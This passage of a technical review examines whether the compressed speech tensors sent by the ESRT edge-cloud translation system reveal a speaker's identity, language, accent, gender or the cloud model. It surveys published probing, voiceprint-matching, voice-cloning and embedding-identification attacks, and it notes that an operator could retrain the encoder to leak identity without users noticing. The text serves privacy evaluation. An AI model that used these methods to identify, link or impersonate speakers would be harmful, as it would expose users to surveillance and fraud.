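| Duration | The tensor retains no information about it | The reconstruction captures it approximately |
| Reconstruction | Compression makes it much harder | One example gives preliminary evidence that it is difficult |
| Further attacks | None tested | Stronger inversion and attribute inference left to future work |

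Du and colleagues now call ESRT "privacy-aware rather than formally privacy-preserving". A formal guarantee is a mathematical limit on what an attacker could learn under stated assumptions. ESRT has none, and the reconstruction test couldn't provide one, because showing that one attack fails doesn't limit what other attacks could learn.

The new description is accurate, and the team deserves credit for correcting the earlier one within about three months. The revision still includes no measurement of how much the tensor reveals about the speaker, so someone deciding whether to use ESRT for a confidential conversation has no better estimate of the risk than before.

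### What the split does achieve

The device keeps the raw recording, as Du and colleagues said. This gives some protection against casual misuse. An employee who opens a stored tensor can't play it in an audio program or feed it to an ordinary speaker-recognition system. Either use would first require building or obtaining a suitable model.

The system also saves bandwidth, at least compared with sending uncompressed audio. Du and colleagues measured the saving on 647 recordings totaling 392 megabytes. The corresponding tensors totaled 77 megabytes for the main variants and 38 for ESRT-12B-Lite, reductions by factors of 5.1 and 10.2. These figures exclude network overhead.

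The saving depends on the length of the recording, because the tensor's size is fixed. Uncompressed speech at ESRT's settings takes 32,000 bytes a second, so the main variants save nothing on recordings shorter than 3.84 seconds. In the MCAT paper, Du and colleagues used "Will it rain tomorrow?" as an example of a very short input. If that question takes two seconds to say, its ESRT tensor is nearly twice as large as the recording.

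ESRT-4B can also run without the cloud. In the revision, Du and colleagues report running the model on a computer with Apple's M5 chip, where the language model needed 8.6 gigabytes of memory and processed about one recording every five seconds. Across all 1,980 language pairs, ESRT-4B averaged 80.3 on COMET, versus 82.7 for ESRT-12B. A user with a recent laptop could therefore avoid sending the tensor or the transcript to a server by accepting somewhat worse translations.

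## Speaker identity in speech tensors

ESRT's developers never tested whether an attacker could recognise speakers from its tensor. Other researchers have run this test on several speech encoders, including the one in a small version of Whisper, and could usually tell the speakers apart.

### How a voiceprint is made and matched

A voiceprint is a vector produced by a neural network trained to name the speaker in many thousands of recordings. To do this well, the network has to produce similar vectors for recordings of the same person and different vectors for different people, whatever they are saying. After training, developers remove the step that picks a name and keep the vector. It has a fixed length, often 192 numbers, and also works for people who were not in the training data.

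Recordings vary in length, so the network pools its vectors for individual moments into one of fixed length, for example by taking the mean and standard deviation of each component over the recording. The words change from moment to moment while the voice stays much the same, so pooling averages out much of the wording.

Bayerl, Brasser and colleagues, in *Privacy-Preserving Speech Processing via STPC and TEEs*, describe a common way to compare two voiceprints. When someone enrols, the system stores a reference voiceprint *y*. It later computes a new voiceprint *x* and the cosine score

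*S*(*x*, *y*) = *x*·*y* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The system accepts the speaker if the score is above a threshold.

Suppose a matcher scores ten pairs of recordings from the same speaker and ten pairs from different speakers, with these invented results:

- Same speaker: 0.91, 0.86, 0.82, 0.77, 0.71, 0.66, 0.62, 0.58, 0.49, 0.35
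- Different speakers: 0.64, 0.54, 0.47, 0.41, 0.36, 0.30, 0.24, 0.19, 0.12, 0.05

| Threshold | False matches | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The two error rates are equal at a threshold of 0.50, so the EER is 20%. Real tests use thousands of pairs. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the original VoxCeleb1 test list, an older statistical method called the i-vector had an EER of 8.8%, and a neural network called ECAPA-TDNN later reduced it to 0.8%.

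An EER describes one comparison at a time. A matcher with a false-match rate of 1% would wrongly match about ten people in a list of 1,000, so an attacker would need other clues to choose among them. Even a shortlist can do harm, so *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (Seo, Aulov et al., 2025) also reports how often the right person appeared among an attacker's top 50 candidates. The rate was 45% for the weakest voice-disguising system tested.

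Many studies of encoders report results for closed-set identification, in which the attacker picks the speaker from a fixed list of people whose voices were in the training data. Open-set verification, which compares recordings of people absent from that data, is harder and closer to the task a server's operator would face.

### Why a word recogniser may keep the voice

Like ESRT's training, ordinary speech recognition training does not penalize the encoder for keeping information about the speaker's voice. The encoder therefore loses that information only if dropping it improves recognition or if the encoder's output lacks the capacity to hold it.

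Some information about a speaker's voice also helps an encoder recognize words. The size and shape of a person's vocal tract shift the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another, so the same vowel looks different in a child's spectrogram and an adult's. An encoder that captures some information about the speaker can adjust for this difference.

The resonances that distinguish vowels also help identify speakers. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, resynthesised speech with one speaker's resonances and another's pitch, then scored the results with an ECAPA-TDNN matcher. Keeping a speaker's resonances preserved 79% of the original same-speaker similarity, while keeping only the pitch preserved 26%. An encoder therefore can't remove a speaker's identity by discarding pitch, and it can't discard the resonances because it needs them to recognise vowels.

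Speech recognition accuracy seems to depend little on whether an encoder keeps or removes speaker identity. *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR* (Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues, 2019) cites a comparison by other researchers, who trained one recogniser to identify speakers as well as words and another to suppress speaker identity. Both methods improved recognition only slightly. They also found that ordinary training, without either method, already made the encoder's output less dependent on the speaker.

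The vectors in a speech tensor usually have enough room for information about both the speaker and the speech sounds. In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) studied versions of wav2vec 2.0, a speech encoder with 768 numbers per vector, trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese. In every version, the vectors varied between speakers in directions largely at right angles to those in which they varied between speech sounds. Later layers can therefore use the information about sounds while ignoring the information about the voice, which remains available to anyone with access to the tensor.

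### Speaker identity layer by layer

To measure what a layer retains, researchers leave the encoder unchanged, collect that layer's output for many recordings and train a small classifier, called a probe, to name the speaker. Zhou and colleagues did this for four encoders, averaging each recording's vectors first. WavLM, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 are self-supervised, meaning that they learned from recordings without transcripts. Whisper learned to transcribe. On Mandarin recordings of 20 speakers, where guessing would be right 5% of the time, the probes named the speaker correctly at these rates:

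| Encoder | Most revealing layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 99.8% (layer 1) | 94.8% (layer 12) |
| HuBERT | 99.5% (layer 5) | 95.3% (layer 12) |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 99.3% (layer 1) | 95.0% (layer 12) |
| Whisper-base | 97.5% (layer 3) | 92.0% (layer 6) |

Speaker identification accuracy fell more with depth on a harder test, with 98 speakers instead of 20. For WavLM, it was around 97% in the earliest layers and around 76% in the last four, compared with about 1% for random guessing.

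Other studies of self-supervised encoders broadly agree that speaker information is clearest in the early layers. Gubian and colleagues found the highest accuracy around layers 2 to 4, regardless of the model's training language. *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (2026) reports that most speaker characteristics correlated best with the outputs of layers 1 to 10.

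The larger versions of Whisper seem to behave differently. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that a simple classifier predicted the speaker's gender with 55.5% accuracy from the start of Whisper's encoder, barely better than guessing, and with 94.6% accuracy from layer 25. In *Whisper-PMFA*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) built speaker-verification models from groups of eight layers of Whisper large-v2, whose encoder has 32. The EER on VoxCeleb1 was 3.93% for the first eight layers, 1.66% for the next eight, 1.42% for layers 17 to 24 and 1.65% for the last eight. An ECAPA-TDNN trained on the same recordings reached 2.00%. A designer therefore can't count on a deeper split point to remove information about the speaker.

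Zhao and colleagues' figures don't apply directly to ESRT, because ESRT uses Whisper's encoder unchanged, whereas Zhao and colleagues retrained the encoder to recognise speakers. Retraining can preserve details that the original weights would have discarded. The result still shows what a dishonest operator could achieve by shipping a modified encoder. When Zhao and colleagues trained only 10.9 million added and auxiliary weights, instead of 487.7 million, they still reached 1.62%.

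Even encoders built for sounds other than speech can reveal who is talking. In *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, Chhaglani (2026) tested four networks that recognise events such as alarms and breaking glass. Each network turned a two-second clip into a single vector. Given one labelled clip from each of five speakers, a simple classifier identified the speaker of other clips with 72% accuracy for CLAP, 52% for PANNs, 51% for AST and 43% for YAMNet, compared with 20% for guessing. CLAP leaked the most even though its vector was the shortest, with 512 numbers to PANNs' 2,048. Five speakers and 100 clips are too few to rank the networks reliably, but the experiment shows that an attacker may need very little labelled speech.

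### The 2019 test of a split recogniser

Srivastava and colleagues tested split inference unusually directly, because they designed their speech recogniser to run its encoder on the user's device and the rest in the cloud. The encoder had a few convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the spectrogram, followed by five recurrent layers, which process a sequence step by step in both directions. Two decoders turned its output into text. All the speech came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings.

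They also tried to remove the speaker's identity through adversarial training. They attached a third branch to the encoder and trained it to name the speaker, while training the encoder to make it fail. The encoder and the two decoders together minimised

*L*(words) − *α* · *L*(speaker)

where *L*(words) measures transcription errors and *L*(speaker) measures the branch's errors in naming the speaker. The branch, meanwhile, tried to make *L*(speaker) as small as possible. A larger *α* puts more weight on hiding the speaker, and *α* = 0 gives an ordinary recogniser.

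Srivastava and colleagues ran two attacks on the encoder's output. The closed-set attack used a classifier of the same design as the adversarial branch to pick the speaker from the 251 people in the branch's training data. After freezing the encoder, they trained this classifier further so that it could adapt. The open-set attack used x-vectors, a type of neural voiceprint, to identify 29 other people. The attacker had one minute of speech from each person and made 997 same-speaker comparisons and 20,653 different-speaker ones. The x-vector network was trained on the encoder's output, so the attack was at least semi-informed in VoicePrivacy's terms.

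| What the attacker received | Words transcribed wrongly | Closed-set accuracy | Open-set EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sound features | – | 93.1% | 5.72% |
| Encoder output, *α* = 0 | 10.9% | 46.3% | 23.07% |
| Encoder output, *α* = 0.5 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 21.97% |
| Encoder output, *α* = 2 | 12.5% | 2.5% | 19.56% |

Ordinary training for speech recognition removed much of the information about speaker identity, halving the closed-set accuracy and quadrupling the EER. But an EER of 23% is still far better for the attacker than guessing, and an attacker with several recordings of each person could combine the scores to reduce errors.

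In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, adversarial training reduced closed-set speaker identification accuracy to 2.5%. In the open-set test, however, the equal error rate (EER) fell by 3.5 percentage points, meaning that speakers became slightly easier to match. Reported alone, the closed-set result could have suggested that the encoder made speakers nearly anonymous.

They suggest several reasons for the difference. The branch was trained to choose among 251 known speakers, which is a different task from comparing unfamiliar voices, and it may have been too small or have trained on too few speakers. It was also trained on 97 hours of speech, while the x-vector network had about 1,389 hours, including copies with added noise and echoes. The encoder was therefore trained against a weaker adversary than the x-vector network used in the test.

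Attackers gained a stronger speaker-recognition model, ECAPA-TDNN, in 2020, and the VoicePrivacy attacker challenge showed how much a stronger matcher can lower the EER of speech that had seemed well protected. The 23% from 2019 therefore probably understates what a current attacker could do with the same encoder. Methods for removing speaker identity have also improved, but they also need to pass the open-set test.

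### Discrete speech tokens

Some speech systems replace vectors with discrete tokens, which are entries in a fixed list of codes. One common method uses k-means clustering to find *k* typical vectors in an encoder's output, then replaces each new vector with the number of the nearest one. With 50 codes, each token takes less than six bits. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) notes that researchers had often assumed, without checking properly, that this step removes information about the speaker and leaves only the words. It cites earlier work that recovered speaker information from such tokens.

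Zhou and colleagues tested how much speaker information the codes retain by trying to identify speakers from how often each code appeared in a recording, ignoring order. Using HuBERT's last layer, they identified the right speaker out of 20 in 40.7% of cases with 50 codes and 84.2% with 1,000. With 1,000 codes from the sixth layer, accuracy was 96.2%. A small set of codes therefore removes a lot of speaker information, but a system that must distinguish sounds more finely needs a larger set, which retains much of it.

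The result also depends on the attack. Zhou and colleagues reached at most 68.8% when they applied the same counting method to EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio into codes. Liang, Li and Lee (2026), in *Text-Independent Speaker Verification Using Discrete Audio Tokens*, recovered far more speaker information from EnCodec's codes. They took a network that makes good voiceprints from ordinary sound features and trained a second network to produce the same voiceprints from the codes. An attacker who can run the encoder could do this with public recordings. The table gives their EERs on VoxCeleb1 and those of an earlier attack trained on more recordings.

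| EnCodec bit rate (kilobits per second) | Earlier attack | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 19.32% | 9.24% |
| 3 | 8.87% | 3.06% |
| 6 | 3.08% | 1.53% |
| 12 | – | 1.15% |
| 24 (18 for the earlier attack) | 2.08% | 1.05% |

The network using ordinary sound features had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.86%, so the codes kept nearly all of the speaker's identity at the higher bitrates. At 3 kilobits per second, the earlier attack's EER was nearly three times what Liang and colleagues later achieved, so relying on it would have underestimated the leakage.

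EnCodec was trained to reproduce sound, so its tokens should be expected to keep the voice. Tokens trained to represent words keep less of it. *DSA-Tokenizer* (2026) describes a system that divides speech into one stream of tokens for the words and another for the sound of the voice. A classifier identified the speaker correctly 2.35% of the time from the word tokens and 23.65% of the time from the voice tokens. The word tokens still allowed transcription with a word error rate of 6.28%. This is encouraging evidence that a server can recover the words without receiving much of the voice, although a better attack might recover more of the voice, as one did for EnCodec.

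### Asking a speech language model

A curious operator could more simply ask the language model on the server whether two recordings have the same speaker. Thebaud and colleagues asked this of six models that accept speech, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini. The EERs on the original VoxCeleb1 list ranged from 22.6% to 45.1%. Most models nevertheless identified the speaker's gender correctly over 90% of the time. On a harder list with no mixed-gender pairs, the EER of the best model, GPT-4o, rose from 22.6% to 38.9%, which suggests that it had relied on broad traits like gender.

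These poor results are weak evidence about what the encoder sends, because nobody had trained the language models to compare voices. In *TS-SP*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured an EER of 32.03% when they only prompted the open model Qwen2.5-Omni. Training the model on 200,000 labelled pairs of recordings reduced this to 7.01%. Training the audio encoder to distinguish speakers, and then the language model to compare them, reduced it to 4.37%. Both procedures adjusted the encoder, so neither shows how much speaker information was available in its original output. The trained models did much worse on CN-Celeb, a collection of Chinese speech from varied settings, with EERs of 16.5% to 16.7%.

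### Linking sessions and imitating the speaker

An attacker can link two sessions without knowing the speaker's name by computing a voiceprint from each session's tensor and comparing the two. Commercial services use the same comparison to separate the voices in a meeting. Ahmed and colleagues gave an IBM service three recordings with several speakers, and it assigned at least 95% of the time in each to the right voice, with no earlier samples of the speakers' voices. That test used ordinary audio, but a matcher trained on tensors would work the same way.

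Linking tensors by speaker adds little when the user is logged in, since the operator already knows which requests belong to the account. It reveals more when several people share an account, when one person keeps separate accounts for work and private life, or when a thief has tensors without account details. Two services that use the same public encoder could also compare tensors to look for users they have in common.

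Large collections make linking less reliable. A thousand tensors form 499,500 pairs, so a false-match rate of 1% would produce about 5,000 false links. An attacker can use times, places and topics to rule out many of these. Once the attacker knows who produced one tensor in a linked group, perhaps from a public video of the same person, they can attach that name to the others. Ahmed and colleagues enrolled 22 people in a Microsoft speaker identification service, which needed only 30 seconds of speech from each. The service then recognised them almost perfectly.

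A voiceprint can also help someone imitate a person. Some speech synthesisers can use a voiceprint to read text in that person's voice. Ahmed and colleagues generated eight sentences for each speaker in this way and submitted them to the Microsoft service, which accepted the cloned speech as the real person's for every speaker but one. An attacker with only a tensor would first have to predict the kind of voiceprint the synthesiser uses, and could try the method Liang and colleagues used for codes.

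However, matching a voice may require less information than imitating it convincingly. Zhou and colleagues found that a classifier could often identify speakers from frequencies above 8,000 hertz alone. When 45 people listened to pairs of these high-frequency recordings from the same speaker, they rated the similarity of the voices at 1.24 on a scale from 1 to 5, lower than the 2.29 they gave to pairs of different speakers recorded with all frequencies. A tensor might likewise contain enough information to match a speaker's voice but too little to clone it convincingly.

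Stolen voiceprints stay useful for a long time because people can't change their voices the way they change passwords. Bayerl and colleagues cite international standards under which stored biometric data should be unlinkable across services, impossible to turn back into the original biometric, and renewable without recording the person again. A system that sends the output of a shared public encoder has none of these properties built in.

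### What is known about tensors of 40×768 numbers

A literature search in December 2026 found no measurement of speaker identity in a tensor like ESRT's, where a frozen Whisper encoder feeds a Q-Former trained only for transcription and translation. The revised ESRT paper, *Parameter- and Bandwidth-Efficient Edge-cloud Many-to-Many Speech-to-Text Translation* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026), says that its design makes recovering the recording less straightforward, but that is a different problem from recognising the speaker. *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Speech Emotion Captioning* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the compact audio features its system sends to the cloud may retain some information about the speaker. Its privacy figure, 18.2%, is the share of draft text tokens sent for checking and doesn't measure what the audio features reveal.

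The 2019 experiment is the closest to ESRT in training, since its ordinary encoder also learned only to recognise words. However, that encoder's output grew with the length of the recording, whereas ESRT has to fit everything into 40 vectors. The Q-Former may therefore discard more of the voice, which would raise the EER above 23%, although a modern matcher would lower it again.

The tensor's small size alone is little evidence that it hides the speaker's identity. Zhou and colleagues reduced the average output of Whisper-base's most revealing layer to 16 numbers per recording and still picked the right speaker out of 20 in 90.2% of cases. With eight numbers, accuracy was 74.5%. ESRT-12B-Lite sends 30,720 numbers per 30-second window, or 16.4 kilobits a second, which is more than EnCodec used at the setting where Liang and colleagues reached an EER of 1.15%. These comparisons show that the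 tensor has ample room for information about the speaker's voice, but not that it contains any, because the three methods keep different information. The method Zhou and colleagues used to shrink the vectors keeps whatever varies most between recordings, EnCodec keeps whatever helps to reproduce the sound, and ESRT's Q-Former keeps what helps with the words.

On this evidence, a matcher trained on ESRT tensors would probably do better than guessing. The published results are consistent with both an equal error rate of a few per cent and one of 30%, but the lower rate would pose a much greater privacy risk to users.

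Q-Formers can transmit a voice when developers train them to. *GEPARD* (2026) describes a speech synthesiser that uses one to condense a sample of someone's voice into eight vectors for cloning. Its developers chose such a small number to stop the network from copying the sample itself. *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues, 2026) uses SALMONN, a speech language model that, like ESRT, has a Q-Former after a Whisper encoder. SALMONN also has a second encoder for general sounds. After training to compare speakers and detect synthetic speech, the model judged 80.5% of speaker comparisons correctly. Adding a training objective that made the averaged Q-Former output differ between speakers raised this to 95.5%, but the model became very poor at detecting synthetic speech.

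An operator who wanted ESRT's tensor to identify speakers could retrain its Q-Former in a similar way and distribute it as a software update. The tensor would still contain 40 vectors of 768 numbers, so users could not detect the change from its size.

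## What remains after language and model labels are removed

A speech tensor has no label naming the speaker, so hiding the speaker means changing the tensor itself. Hiding the language or the model looks easier because systems often send these as readable tags that a developer could delete. Du and colleagues counted the absence of a language tag and the uninformative tensor shape among ESRT's privacy mechanisms.

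Removing a label doesn't hide a fact from anyone who can infer it from the remaining data, which is possible only if the fact influenced that data. The spoken language influences the tensor because it determines the sounds that the encoder processes. ESRT's device computes the tensor from the recording alone, so it would send the same numbers whether the user wanted a translation into Polish or Turkish. Nobody could infer the target language from the tensor, so the server needs the tag to know which language to translate into.

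### Reading the language with a linear probe

The probes that identify speakers from an encoder's output can also identify languages, if an attacker trains them on recordings in known languages. From the averaged vector *h* of a recording, the probe gives every language *ℓ* a score:

*s*_ℓ = *w*_ℓ · *h* + *b*_ℓ

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, *p*_ℓ = exp(*s*_ℓ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ). Training adjusts only the weights *w* and constants *b* to raise the probability of the correct language. *Adapting Where It Matters* (2026) applies this method to the decoder of Whisper, the half that writes the text, with only five passes through the training data. For vectors of 768 numbers and 45 languages, such a probe has 34,605 adjustable numbers, few enough to train on an ordinary laptop.

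Researchers who study how models work keep their probes simple so that a high score reflects what the encoder has computed rather than what the probe computed. An attacker has no reason to keep the probe simple, so a linear probe's accuracy is a lower bound on what an attacker with the same data could achieve.

In *A Comparative Study of Pre-trained Speech Encoders and Training Objectives*, Basu, J and colleagues (2026) tested two encoders on 42 languages spoken in India. One was Whisper-medium's encoder, and the other was FastConformer, trained on speech in more than 60 Indian languages. They trained a pooling layer and a linear classifier on about eight hours of speech per language from the Vaani collection. They then tested the result on other Vaani speakers and on two collections recorded elsewhere, FLEURS and Kathbath, which cover 13 and 11 of the 42 languages.

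| Encoder | Vaani | FLEURS | Kathbath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, unchanged | 56.0% | 61.9% | 57.7% |
| Whisper, retrained for the task | 71.8% | 72.7% | 68.3% |
| FastConformer, unchanged | 67.4% | 94.2% | 90.9% |
| FastConformer, retrained for the task | 67.6% | 89.9% | 87.4% |

Random guessing among 42 languages would be right 2.4% of the time. Whisper did far better but still made many errors, partly because the test was unusually hard. Whisper was not trained to transcribe many of the languages, such as Surgujia and Halbi, and several of the 42 are closely related. When Basu and colleagues retrained Whisper with a classifier organised by language family, its accuracy was 92.3% for English, 85.9% for Dravidian languages such as Tamil, and 58.7% for the central Indo-Aryan group, which includes Hindi, Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi.

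Du and colleagues chose ESRT's 45 languages because the system can transcribe them. The languages come from 11 families and include some close pairs, such as Indonesian and Malay, but no cluster as dense as the central Indian one. They would probably be easier for a probe to tell apart than Basu and colleagues' 42 languages.

Probes have scored almost perfectly on easier language pairs, but these scores may not reflect language alone. In *Understanding Multilingual Medical ASR Adaptation Through Layer-Wise Analysis*, Kahali, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that probes could separate English from German medical speech almost perfectly at every layer of Whisper-small's encoder. The English recordings were medical phrases spoken by many people, while the German ones came from physicians performing catheter procedures at one hospital. A probe could have scored well by recognising the operating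 room or the physician's voice. Kahali and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which makes their result much weaker evidence than a test with many speakers for each language and similar recording conditions across languages.

An encoder like Whisper's may also make languages harder to tell apart. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (2025) reports that the encoder represents translations of a sentence similarly enough that a search can match some of them. A representation of meaning alone might not reveal the language, but Whisper was also trained to identify the language, which directly favored keeping that information in the encoder's output.

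Similar representations can also differ in ways that a probe detects easily. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compared speech in seven speaking styles using CKA, a measure of how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged, where 1 means identically. At the last layer of Whisper-large-v2's encoder, every pair of styles scored about 0.99. Yet a linear probe on that layer identified the style correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The differences between styles were consistent but small relative to the other variation, so a designer who measured only overall similarity would have missed them.

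### Forty-five languages through one tensor

Suppose first that the server could transcribe a tensor without being told the language. Anyone with the server's half of the model could then produce the transcript and recognise the language from the text. Information theory states this as an inequality. Let *L* be the language, *Z* the tensor and *T* a transcript computed from *Z* alone. Then

*I*(*L*; *Z*) ≥ *I*(*L*; *T*)

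where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Computing the transcript can't add information about the recording, so the tensor must reveal at least as much about the language as the transcript does.

Compression does little to prevent this. Identifying one of 45 equally common languages takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, while ESRT's smallest tensor has 491,520 bits. Dropping the language would save almost no space and would remove information that helps the network choose the right words.

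ESRT's server also receives the source-language tag, so the transcript depends on both the tensor and the tag, and the inequality no longer shows whether the tensor alone identifies the language. The tensor could in principle hold a language-neutral sequence of speech sounds, with the tag determining which language's words to look for. Even that sequence would usually identify the language, because sounds from Finnish speech rarely form sensible Vietnamese sentences. An attacker with the server's half of the model could try all 45 tags and keep the one whose transcript the model rates most probable.

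This attack could fail if a false tag made the model translate the speech instead of transcribing it, because the output would be fluent text in the wrong language. A probe trained on labelled tensors avoids that problem and doesn't need the server's half of the model. There are no published results for either attack on ESRT.

Deleting the language tag is most likely to protect privacy when two languages sound nearly the same. Hindi and Urdu share their speech sounds and much of their everyday vocabulary but use different scripts. Basu and colleagues found that both encoders often confused them, and FastConformer labelled nearly all Urdu as Hindi. ESRT supports both languages, and for an everyday sentence the tag may determine the script. Deleting it could therefore hide which language the user had selected, and that choice can hint at nationality or religion. Deleting the tag would do much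 less for a speaker of Hungarian or Japanese.

### Traits that no label ever named

The encoder's output can reveal the user's accent even though the messages contain no readable label for it. *Beyond Transcription* reports that probes on the encoder of Whisper-large-v3, which ESRT also uses, identified the speaker's accent with 97.0% average accuracy at layer 22 and distinguished noisy from clean recordings with 90.0% accuracy at layer 27. An accent can suggest where a person grew up even when they are speaking a second language, so it may be more sensitive than the language. The probes used encoder output that no Q-Former had condensed, so the figures for ESRT's tensor could be lower.

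A deeper split point may remove some of these traits and leave others. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) examined a language model that takes in sound without a separate speech encoder. A linear probe identified the speaker with 99.7% accuracy at layer 6, but 1.6% at layer 24 and 0.4% at layer 48, close to the 0.2% expected from guessing. The speaker's recorded sex remained almost perfectly readable through the last layer.

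That is a much sharper loss of speaker identity than researchers have found in most speech encoders. A stronger attack might still succeed where a linear probe fails, though, and a device would have to run about half of this model to benefit. Developers also have to test each trait separately, because the representation at layer 48 would have seemed anonymous in a test of speaker recognition, even though an attacker could still sort the users by sex.

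Lyu and colleagues found the same problem with text. *Selective Semantic State Editing for Private Edge-Cloud Inference in SLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the leakage for a small language model split between a device and the cloud. The attacker sees the hidden states at the split point and trains a classifier to infer the user's gender and age group. Before any defence was applied, the classifier was right 66.9% of the time for gender and 66.5% for age group.

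An attacker can achieve high accuracy by mostly guessing the most common group, so Wang and colleagues also report macro-F1. This metric scores each group from 0 to 1, penalising both missed members and false inclusions, then averages the scores with equal weight. The attacker's macro-F1 was 0.654 for gender but only 0.540 for age group, so the attacker probably did poorly on the less common age groups.

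An accuracy of 67% on one message is a weak basis for judging a particular person, but a server usually receives many messages from each user. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 15 messages would be right about 91% of the time. The true gain would be smaller, because a classifier that misjudges one of a person's messages will tend to misjudge others. Deleting labels has no effect on this attack, since users never stated their gender or age in the messages.

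### What equal shapes hide about the model

The claim that equal tensor shapes hide the cloud's language model is true in one case, when two cloud models share exactly the same encoder and Q-Former. The device then sends the same numbers for a given recording, so no analysis of the tensor can reveal which model will process it.

ESRT doesn't appear to meet that condition. Whisper's encoder stays frozen, but Du and colleagues trained the Q-Former in all three stages, together with the rest of each model. ESRT-4B and ESRT-12B should therefore have different Q-Formers, whose outputs have the same shape but different statistics. For example, one might tend to produce slightly larger values in the third position of its twelfth vector.

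Very small differences can be enough, because a tensor contains so many numbers. Suppose that the average of each number differs between the two models by *δ* standard deviations, and that the tensor behaves like *n* independent, normally distributed numbers. A classifier that adds up the evidence and draws the line halfway between the models has an error rate of

Φ(−*δ*√*n* / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *δ* = 0.02 and all 61,440 numbers independent, the classifier would be wrong about 0.7% of the time. Real activations are strongly correlated, so *n* might be closer to 1,000, and the error rate would then be about 38%. But an attacker who captured 50 unrelated tensors from one device could combine them and reduce it to about 1%. These values are invented, and only a test on real ESRT tensors could supply the right ones.

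Some evidence suggests that models leave recognisable patterns in their representations. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) uses a calibrated version of CKA to distinguish pairs of encoders from the same family from unrelated pairs, with an AUC of 0.92. A randomly chosen related pair therefore scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For audio encoders, separating models by architecture gave an AUC of 0.917.

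This method requires running the same inputs through both encoders, so it suits someone who has the device's software and wants to know where it came from. Someone with captured tensors but no recordings would need a classifier trained on tensors from each candidate model. The similarity between an encoder and an altered copy fell steadily as the alteration grew stronger, so a user who had kept an old copy could also use the method to detect that an update had replaced the encoder.

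The cloud's language model is harder to hide from customers, who can study its replies, than from someone looking at tensors. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that used a few specially written questions to recognise which of 42 language model versions had answered, with over 95% accuracy. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) attributes ordinary answers to models by comparing embeddings of the text. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 74.9% after subtracting the average embedding of the answers to each prompt, which removes much of what the answers have in common. The subtraction requires answers from every candidate model to the same prompt, so it is less practical against a single intercepted reply.

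### Finding the encoder by asking questions

An attacker who wants to recover a user's input usually gains more from knowing the encoder than from knowing the language model behind it. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows the embedding model and can query it freely, and trains an attack on pairs of texts and embeddings. Raelijohn and colleagues reviewed attacks that reconstruct text from embeddings and found that all of them needed either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked pairs. Hiding the encoder would therefore be a useful defence if it stayed hidden.

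An embedding-based search system turns a question and a collection of passages into vectors and returns the passages closest to the question. Its operator usually keeps both the vectors and the name of the embedding model secret. Raelijohn and colleagues' attacker sees only which passages come back, in no particular order. The attacker submits the same query to each candidate model on a copy of the public collection and eliminates any candidate that returns a different set from the target system's. Strings of random letters and instructions such as "Short answer only" can make useful queries because they have no obvious best match, so different models return different passages.

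Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, extended the idea to systems that return only a written answer. For each candidate embedding model, they searched for a query that would retrieve passages on a chosen topic under that model but not under others. If the system's answer showed that all its source passages were on that topic, the attacker had identified the model. They tested 53 embedding models but gave the attacker only 19 of them, so the attacker's correct response for the other 34 was "none of these".

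The attacker was right every time when the system showed a full ranking, 94.3% of the time when it showed three unordered passages, and 92.5% of the time when it showed only the written answer. Garra and colleagues conclude that keeping the embedding model obscure provides little security. Split inference makes it easier for an attacker to start in one respect, because the encoder is on every user's device. But these attacks wouldn't help a thief who has stored tensors and can't query the service.

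### Translating vectors from an unknown encoder

An attacker who has only a large set of text embeddings from an unknown model may still be able to learn something about the texts. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. The attacker cannot query the model or obtain any matching texts, and knows only that the documents are text and what language they are in. The paper's method, vec2vec, learns to convert the unknown embeddings into those of a familiar model, for which tools to extract information about the text already exist.

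It relies on different models arranging texts in similar patterns. If two models both place invoices near receipts and far from poems, an attacker can try to line up the two patterns, much as one could match two unlabelled star maps of the same sky. Let *F* convert unknown vectors into the familiar model's space and *G* convert familiar vectors back. Training pursues several aims at once. A separate network tries to distinguish converted vectors from genuine ones, and *F* and *G* learn to fool it. A vector *u* converted there and back should return to its starting point, so training reduces

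‖*G*(*F*(*u*)) − *u*‖²

The conversion should also preserve how similar any two vectors *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ are to each other, so training reduces

(*u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ − *F*(*u*ᵢ) · *F*(*u*ⱼ))²

Leaving out either of these two terms made the method fail completely in Jha and colleagues' tests.

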